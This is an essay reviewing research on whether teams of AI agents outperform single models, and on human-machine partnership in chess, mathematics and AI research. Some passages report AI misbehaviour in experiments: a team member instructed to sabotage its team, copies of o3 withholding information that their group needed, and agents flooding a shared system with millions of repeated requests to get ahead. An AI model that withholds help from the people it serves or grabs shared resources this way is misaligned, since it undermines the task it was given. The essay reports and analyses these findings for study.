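To find out why teams waste expertise, Pappu and colleagues used exercises from research on human groups. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The score is the total number of places by which the items differ from NASA's ranking, so a lower score is better. The researchers made some models experts by giving them NASA's reasons for its ranking.

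An expert working alone had an average error of about 15. A team of four experts had an error of about 16, so discussion by itself did little harm. A team with one expert had an error of about 25, even though all its members knew who the expert was.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their experts because members sought compromise. In one transcript, the expert explained that a portable heating unit was not very useful, since the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another member agreed that these were good points but proposed a compromise that moved the heating unit up to about eighth place. The more often members proposed such compromises, the further the team fell behind its expert (a correlation of 0.55). Teams whose members deferred to the expert did better.

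Since three members knew much less than the fourth, the best weights would have given them almost no influence. Human groups in similar experiments usually matched their expert once they knew who that was, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

Among teams of two, four and eight, the larger teams fell further behind their expert. The expert made up half of the smallest team but only an eighth of the largest. An automated search for better instructions reduced the error on the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, but the new instructions were for the other members to copy the expert exactly. The expert alone still did better, with an error of 13.6.

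Compromise also protected the team when the researchers told one member to sabotage it. The others diluted that member's influence, and the team's ranking hardly got worse. These exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer more sensibly.

### Giving one model the same budget

Suppose five agents answer a question and then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. They have made ten calls to a model, and half of those calls include four extra answers to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of single answers that would use as many tokens. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, it is

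*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. If questions and answers are equally long, *r* is one half, and the five agents use as many tokens as 20 single answers. A fair test would let one model answer 20 times and take the most common answer.

Few published tests have been this fair. *PACE* combines results from nine studies to measure how much that matters. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single model that answered once, but in 53 of them the team's advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times and vote. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that answered several times or had the same budget as the team.

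In one of the nine studies, the apparent gain from debate came from having five answers instead of one, and debating those answers gave a worse result than simply voting on them. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five answers from which the debate started 74.7%. The debate also used more computation than the vote.

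Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also offers a simple model of how debate can lower accuracy. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of the agents are right, that fraction changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the threshold is 60%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 70% fall to 65%. The same tendency to be persuaded therefore helps weak models and harms strong ones. In a real debate the probabilities would also depend on how many of the other agents were right, which the model ignores.

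### Why handing over work can lose information

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions, such as where the director of a certain film went to school, required linking several facts. They tested four models and five kinds of team, including agents that debated, specialists with different roles, and a sequence of agents that each did one step.

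| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

These scores are averages over all four models and two sets of questions. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At the highest token limits, the teams and the single agent differed by less than a point. The results are therefore better evidence that teams add nothing on such questions than that they lower scores. The single agent also used far fewer of its permitted tokens than the teams did.

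Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, two copies debating each other answered 47.0% of the harder set of questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for one copy working alone. But a single copy got 45.5% when its instructions encouraged it to think for longer, so most of the gain did not require a second copy.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Suppose one agent reads all the material and sends a message to a second agent, which answers using only that message. The message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the material did. A single agent with the full material could write the same message to itself and apply the best possible rule for answering from it, so the best it can achieve is at least as good as the best the two agents can achieve.

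The theorem applies to an ideal reader. A real model may overlook an important sentence in a long document, and another agent that first picked out the relevant facts could help it. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent did better when 30% were replaced, but the sequence of agents did better at 70%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that exchanging messages is also a way to do more computation, which can help a real model even if the messages contain nothing new.

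The theorem also assumes that one agent could have all the information. If a hospital's records and a laboratory's data must stay in separate places, the agent at each place lacks the other's data, so communication can add information.

A team of AI agents can outperform a single model that uses more computation. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares ways of using the model Llama-3.1-70B to make predictions from clinical notes. Letting the model answer repeatedly used about 19,000 tokens per note, ten times as many as a single answer, and barely improved the results. A system that consulted three specialist agents, and held a further review only when they disagreed, used 15,500 tokens and scored highest, with 87.5 on a scale that penalizes both missed and false diagnoses. Specialists with different instructions look for different things, so they may catch what repeated answers to the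 same prompt all miss. Simple majority voting achieved much of the benefit with fewer tokens, scoring 85.8 with 6,300.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Most of these experiments used questions that a model can answer in a single response. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to take many actions, such as searching the web or editing files. They ran 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents, agents with a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone.

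An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for each benchmark. The changes in this table are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
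| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involved typing commands into a computer, independent agents gained 1.7% and agents with a coordinator lost 19.2%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

The two extremes differ in whether the work can be divided. When a team analyzes a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. A single agent with the same budget tended to look at each source less thoroughly. Making a stone wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, in that order. Teams split this into separate jobs anyway, assigned one agent to check an inventory that every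 agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that more agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. They describe it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in success on configurations it had not seen (*R*² of 0.373).

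Some of this pattern would arise even without a real effect, because a lucky run raises a single agent's score and makes the team's gain look small. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, take account of this. They also note that each of the 16 cases used only 20 tasks, and that the relationship behind the 45% threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among related configurations.

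Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer while following a company's policies. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent spoke to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

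This experiment tested only one team, and that team was badly designed. The agent that planned the work was never given the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and about three quarters of its instructions to change the database did not go through exactly as written. The single agent had information about both the customer and the tools, so it could not have this problem. The result shows how much a badly designed division of labor can hurt performance, but a better team might have done much better.

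### A search by 45 agents

Looking for security flaws in software is easy to divide among agents, because they can read different files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. The agents, all copies of Claude Mythos Preview, shared a forum, chose their own targets and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, the researchers assigned separate agents a part of the code each to search.

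The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, the researchers had restricted the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the vulnerabilities the coordinating agents found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

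The team's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have matched it, or they might all have searched the same promising files, which a shared forum helps to prevent. The agents in the team also built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods. The team missed nine that the independent agents found, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

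### Agents that depend on one another

When agents search for flaws separately, one agent's failure does not hinder the others, but agents that write parts of the same program have to make those parts fit together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a test with more than 650 programming tasks in which two agents had to make changes that could conflict. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they shared the work. Letting them send messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner acknowledged the warning and carried on.

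Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. All the games were bad, whether the agents organized themselves, had set roles or took orders from a chief executive. Older models made hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes into the finished program.

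In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test to separate a model's ability to do a task alone from its ability to do it with a partner. They gave two copies of a model the same small maze, with different squares hidden on each copy's map. The two had to agree on every move. As a baseline, a single agent received both maps. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a partner than alone, although the partner was identical. In one case, the first agent gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row.

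Pairs of unequal models did better when the stronger one went first. The weaker model could even take over after a few turns, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in establishing a shared way to describe the problem.

Some agents also fail to help when they would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks that required information held by other copies. They told the copies to maximize the group's total revenue, and sharing carried no penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, and the more capable o3 completed only 17%.

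To find the cause, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached 15%. The main problem was that copies of o3 withheld information. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models with this problem, so the failure does not seem to be a fixed limit on their abilities.

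### Hidden profiles

Hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared facts favor the wrong choice, are as hard for many AI teams as for people. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and divided the decisive facts among the agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

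The Mythos 5 groups did far better than their best member could have done with only its own share of the facts, which would usually have led it to choose wrongly. They did worse than one member would have done with everyone's information. It is therefore better to give all the facts to one agent when they can be put in one place, and to use a group when they can't, for instance because the facts belong to different companies.

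How well a group pools its information depends partly on how much its members can tell each other. *TeamGym* (2026) tested teams of agents that had different information and had to reach a decision, with a limit on the length of each message. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 tokens brought no further improvement. Very short messages lose important facts, as Tran and Kiela's argument predicts, but beyond a certain length, something other than message length limits the team's success.

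### Models that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors reduce what a team can gain from voting or checking answers, and language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement has an obvious cause, such as one model being a modified version of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known link.

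More accurate models were also more correlated, so the best models may have less to correct in one another than weaker models do. This could help explain why teams tend to add less as their members improve.

An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had guessed at random among these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. A few of these questions may have errors in the answer key, but any team drawn from these models would have been marked wrong on all 160.

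Copies of one model are often even more alike, in their choices as well as their mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a programming project, 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar programs failed in similar ways.

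Such habits can be harmful as well as wasteful. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could do only a limited number of jobs, and they all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. But the argument that millions of copies of an AGI would amount to a superintelligence depends on the copies doing different useful things. If they all try the same approach, a million copies may find little more than one copy would.

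### One model in several roles

A single model can also play several parts in a system. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, choose tests and question one another's conclusions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tests it on difficult cases in which it starts with little information and has to ask for the rest.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated medical cost per case |
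|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With models from several companies, the system raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that a well-designed procedure can improve on what a model achieves alone. The costs cover medical care such as tests, but not computation, so this is not a comparison at equal computing budgets. A single copy of o3 might have closed part of the gap if it had reasoned for longer or been told to question its first diagnosis and consider the price of each test.

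The gain also doesn't require several different models, since all the physicians on the panel are the same model with different instructions. The system seems to work by making that model take steps it would otherwise skip. A later model might take those steps without any instructions, and the panel would then add less.

### When one model absorbs the team

Some models may already simulate a discussion of this kind internally. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason well partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. Evans and colleagues base part of their case for societies of AI agents on this idea. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed much more variety of personality and expertise than the output of models not trained to reason. This correlation doesn't show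 that the variety improves reasoning, since reasoning models differ from the others in many ways.

If the proposal is right, it would help explain why external debate adds so little to a reasoning model. Training would have taught a single model the team's method. The model can already propose an answer, criticize it and try another, and it does not have to compress its reasoning into messages.

Developers can also do this deliberately, by training a single model on a team's answers. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) had three small language models work together, trained each on the team's output, and then had the improved models work together again. After up to three rounds, the individual models had improved by 8.0% on average across 15 benchmarks, and the team by 14.9%.

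In one version, the team was a program that sent each question to whichever model seemed best suited to it. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the average model's score rose from 82.4% to 90.4% after training, and the final team scored 89.9%. A single model could therefore replace the team with no loss of accuracy and at lower cost. But the original team had scored only 79.6% on these problems, less than its average member, so the models cannot have improved only by imitating a better team. Some of the improvement probably came from the extra training itself.

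A team may show strong synergy this year, but a single model trained on its answers may match it next year. The team then has to improve again to stay ahead of its best member. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the teams improved more than their members did, so a new team can still add something after its members have absorbed the previous team's abilities.

This could also bring the second argument for superintelligence back to a single machine. If a group of models could repeatedly solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and developers could train one model on the solutions, that model would gain the group's abilities. This would work only as long as each new team could solve problems that its members could not. Feng and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards and had many gaps that the others could fill. The most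 capable models have fewer such gaps, and their errors overlap more.

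## What chess, mathematics and research practice show

Most experiments on people working with AI last a few hours at most. Chess players have competed with computer help since 1998, and mathematicians and AI companies now use models in long, difficult projects. This evidence covers stronger players and harder problems than the experiments do, but it has no control groups, so a tournament result, for example, seldom shows how the same people or machines would have done alone.

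### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team chose each move by plurality vote. Each pair of moves took 48 hours. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, four young analysts had 12 hours to write recommendations, the public had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and the organizers took six hours to check the votes.

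Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996. The 1999 crowd was much better organized, largely because of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst who was already the US women's champion. She kept a branching record of the lines people suggested on the game's forum and the refutations others found, so members did not repeat one another's work. Some much stronger players, including the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, sent her their ideas. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 18th, it did so even though the other three analysts all preferred a different move.

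After 50 moves each side had a queen and two or fewer pawns, and later computer analysis proved the position was a draw with correct play. On move 54 the World Team gave up a pawn, as Krush and others on the forum had recommended, which allowed Kasparov to force a win. The other three analysts had proposed two other moves between them, either of which would have kept the draw. The World Team resigned after 62 moves and four months. Kasparov said he had never spent so long analyzing a game.

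The crowd had no reliable way to tell when its usual leader was wrong. On move 54, its recommendations included a right move, but it did not pick it. A vote among the four analysts would have saved the draw, but the same rule would have rejected Krush's 18th move, one of the team's best.

The World Team came close to a draw with Kasparov, who was stronger than any of its members, but this does not establish strong synergy. To establish that, we would need to know how Khalifman or Krush would have done alone against Kasparov, with a day or more for each move and the same chess programs. Kasparov also had help, since he consulted two other players at times and read the World Team's forum during the game.

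### Two amateurs and three computers

Kasparov also promoted a kind of chess in which both players consult computers, and the first such match took place in León, Spain, in 1998. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any help, including engines (chess-playing programs) and grandmasters. Players call a team of people and engines a centaur.

The best-known freestyle result is from June 2005, when Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the tournament with three ordinary computers (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human colleague and computers of his own. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in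 every 300 games, so Cramton and Stephen's own playing strength cannot explain the result.

They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each of them then explored different lines, and they compared the most promising ones in two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions, and they tried to compensate for the horizon effect, which is an engine's failure to account for anything beyond the depth of its search. In the decisive game, almost every engine they consulted ranked a quiet pawn move first on move 23. They moved their queen instead, to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square.

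Preparation also mattered. Stephen had already run hundreds of games between engines using the opening they played in that game, and he had found their surprising 16th move in an old correspondence game. They were still following his preparation when Dobrov began spending two or three minutes on each move.

Machines without human help did worse in 2005. Hydra, a program that ran on special hardware, entered the Freestyle tournament with two machines, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both were eliminated in the main section. The last unaided machine lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker computer, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

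This supports the claim that a person could improve on an engine in 2005, but a single win decided the four-game final. Nobody entered the amateurs' three computers without the amateurs, or gave an unaided engine Stephen's prepared openings. The team did not repeat its success two years later, when it entered another freestyle tournament as ZackS and finished 54th of 112, with four points from eight games.

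### Whether people still add anything to an engine

That 2007 tournament came close to a comparison of centaurs and engines. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) reports that about half the participants let their engines play automatically. An unaided engine, Rybka on 32 processors, came first. Five of the ten entries that qualified for the final were unaided engines, and none of the grandmasters qualified. If people had still added a great deal, unaided engines should have made up much less than half of the qualifiers.

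The comparison is imperfect because entrants chose their own hardware, and few had 32 processors. The final also supports the opposite conclusion, since Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won it after qualifying as a centaur. He knew the engine better than anyone, so he may have been able to correct it where others could not.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, centaurs (human-computer teams) outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The most detailed analysis of the moves is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's top-ranked move, but just under half of the top places when the ranking used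 average error size instead.

Much of the computers' success on the second measure came from test matches that gave them more time than freestyle players had. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, or 70 to 110 minutes for the first 40 moves. Some freestyle entrants were also unaided engines, so the freestyle figures are a poor measure of what people added. A fair test would have given the same engine the same time and hardware, with and without a person.

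By 2017 an engine, Zor, had won a freestyle tournament in which the best centaur came third. When engines disagreed in the early tournaments, people often decided which one to trust. That decision became important again once engines worked on quite different principles, but a program now makes it, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). A combination of engines may therefore still be better than any one of them, even without a person on the team.

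Correspondence chess offers a longer record. Players have days for each move, and the international federation, the ICCF, lets them use engines. CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, lists the results of the world championship finals, and the share of drawn games has risen steeply:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
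| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The fall at the end is misleading because one player in the 32nd final lost 13 of his 16 games, so at most four of the other 120 games had a winner. In the 33rd final, ten players shared the title. The forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) records 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. A month later there were nine wins, after the death of one of the players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. By 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*), and organizers were testing a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw.

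In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes what people used to add to engine analysis. In one earlier game, a book and the engines of the day all favored castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame the defender could draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. Such discoveries became much rarer once engines used neural networks. One of his wins in the 32nd final came from a clerical error. In another game he spent dozens of moves maneuvering to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and still drew. He thinks very long plans like this may be the main hope left for human players.

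The draws show that a person with an engine can seldom beat another person with an engine, but the people may still add something. If both sides play almost perfectly, nearly every game will end in a draw however much or little the people contribute, so a small improvement would not show up in the results. No unattended engine competed with the same hardware and the same weeks to think. If one did, and scored as well as the human players over many games, there would be little reason to think that people still helped.

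### Who did what in the mathematical results of 2026

The goal and rules of chess stay the same, so we can follow one kind of partnership for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 came within months of each other, from different models and on different problems, and the work was divided in different ways.

| Result | Source of the argument | Means of checking | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
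| Ilin's plasma theorem | Gemini wrote the informal proof, and other programs formalized it under Ilin's direction | Lean, plus a mathematician who corrected the statement | The programs without Ilin |
| Jacobian counterexample | People using the model Fable | A short calculation | Fable without guidance, and the people without Fable |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A research system that ran an Anthropic model | Lean and human experts | The same model without the surrounding system |
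| OpenAI's October manuscripts | An unreleased model, usually given one prompt | Lean code for about 45% of the papers | The model with mathematicians to help it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Lean | Claude without Alpöge |

OpenAI's manuscripts come closest to showing what a model can do alone. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 of them, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The total is useful because announcements of a single proof do not show how many attempts failed. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026).

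A model that works with a proof checker is a composite system, even if no person takes part. About 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A proof checker mainly adds confidence that an argument is right. It would reject a step with the wrong sign, so it removes much of the risk that an unchecked manuscript carries. It also makes additional attempts more useful, because it can pick out the ones that work.

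The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a research system built around a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified the proof, and Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) adds that human experts have gone through and understood it.

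The surrounding system may have made the difference here, for example by letting the model build on its earlier attempts, or it may have mattered only because it gave the model three days of computation. To find out which, someone would have to let the model work on the conjecture for three days without the system. Many studies of AI teams also lack this kind of comparison with equal computation.

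A recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps that move points around by polynomial formulas. It holds that if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture. People working with Anthropic's Fable found such a counterexample for three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. One cannot tell from the finished formula how much of the search the people directed.

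In Ilin's project and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician directed the model for much longer. Ilin's contribution is easier to identify because he kept the programs from proving a weaker theorem than he intended, and Lean could not do that.

These results do not clearly show that human involvement declined steadily during the year. Ilin supervised for 50 hours in the spring, and by October one prompt was often enough. But the problems differed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which Alpöge took part, came a month after OpenAI's manuscripts. People may still help most on the hardest problems, or mathematicians may choose to take part in the most famous ones.

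The most informative test would use the more than 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress. Mathematicians could work with the model on a random sample of these, while the model alone received extra computation on the same problems. If the mathematicians and the model together solved more than the model alone, people would still be improving the results, even though the model can prove hundreds of theorems without them.

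### Research and the judgment of proposals

Research includes work that no proof checker can verify, such as deciding what to study and whether a result is interesting. Anthropic has tried to measure how much of this its own model, Claude, does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

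This is a large change in six months, but it measures who led the work, not how good it was. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role or be based on a different definition of leading from the staff's. The company may also have handed over the easiest work first, in which case the share could rise quickly and then slow down. We would learn more if Anthropic had randomly assigned similar projects to Claude alone, to researchers alone, and to both together, and had reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

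The estimate does suggest that people were still needed, both to supervise the work that Claude led and in the other 74%, which Claude did not lead. It does not show whether the supervision improved the research or only protected the company against rare mistakes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one kind of judgment that supervisors need by having models choose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, where two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

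With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score about 60% or better roughly one time in 25. That score was also the best among several models, so even the strongest model may have had little ability to judge proposals. The evidence that humans did better is more convincing. The newer models could prove hard theorems, so their low scores suggest that being good at solving problems does not automatically make a model good at judging proposals.

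TASTE measures agreement with experts, though, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Researchers could remove this problem by following the proposals for a few years and scoring both people and models by how the research turned out.

The test also didn't include people working with models. The person is the stronger component on this task, and under the voting rule from the section on mathematical results, someone who is right 77% of the time should never change a choice on the advice of an independent adviser who is right 60% of the time. The model could help only if it gave useful reasons, or if someone knew which proposals it judged well.

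### A lead that may not last

Chess suggests a pattern in which people are at first better than machines, then a person with a machine is better than either alone, and finally the machine does as well without the person. If this pattern is general, the lead of human-machine systems in any field would be temporary.

Chess fits the pattern reasonably well, although the tournaments do not give exact dates. Centaurs did well in 2005, half of the qualifiers were unaided engines by 2007, and an engine finished ahead of every centaur in 2017. Chess favors this outcome because its rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and engines can practice against each other without limit. A person's advantage also came largely from correcting known weaknesses in the engines, which programmers could then remove.

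Some controlled trials fit the last stage, such as those in which physicians using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. In others, a combination still does best, as when the diagnoses of physicians and models are pooled. These studies differ in method as well as date, so they cannot show a single field moving from one stage to the next.

Mathematics only partly fits this pattern. Models now prove theorems with little or no direction, as they would in the last stage, but nobody has shown that mathematicians no longer add to what the best models can do. The middle stage might also be very short in some fields, because a model that improves fast enough could go from needing constant help to needing none before anyone has measured how well it works with people.

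TASTE does not yet fit the pattern, because people alone outperformed every model and there is no record of how people and models perform together. Kasparov's game against the World cannot test the pattern either, because it compared one player with a crowd, and the chess programs of 1999 were no help to the crowd in the final endgame.

One possible exception is choosing goals and problems. People posed all the problems in the table of mathematical results, and chess doesn't test this ability because every player has the same goal. But part of choosing a problem is the skill of forecasting which problems a solver can solve and which solutions will lead to others, and machines may become better at it than people. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, for example, the 45 agents did well largely because they chose their own targets.

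Chess players also make choices of this kind within a fixed goal. Cramton and Stephen decided which opening to prepare, and Edwards picked one that his opponent had handled badly before. Players once won games through such choices, but the recent draws suggest that these choices now seldom decide a game. So even though picking a promising line of research is further from calculation than proving a theorem is, that alone is not a good reason to expect it to remain a human specialty.

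The other part of choosing a goal is deciding what people want. If patients prefer a treatment with fewer side effects to one that works slightly faster, that preference helps determine which research is worth doing. A machine might predict the preference better than any doctor, but whether it was right would still depend on what the patients wanted. People could keep this role after they had stopped improving the work itself, so the role is weak evidence that a human-machine system will stay more capable than a machine alone.

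An experiment could test the part of choosing problems that is a skill. Mathematicians, a model, and a group of both would each choose 100 problems from the same list, and one solver would attempt all of them with the same budget. Judges who did not know who had chosen each problem would rate how much the solutions mattered. If the mixed group's problems led to the best results, people would still be contributing something the model lacked.
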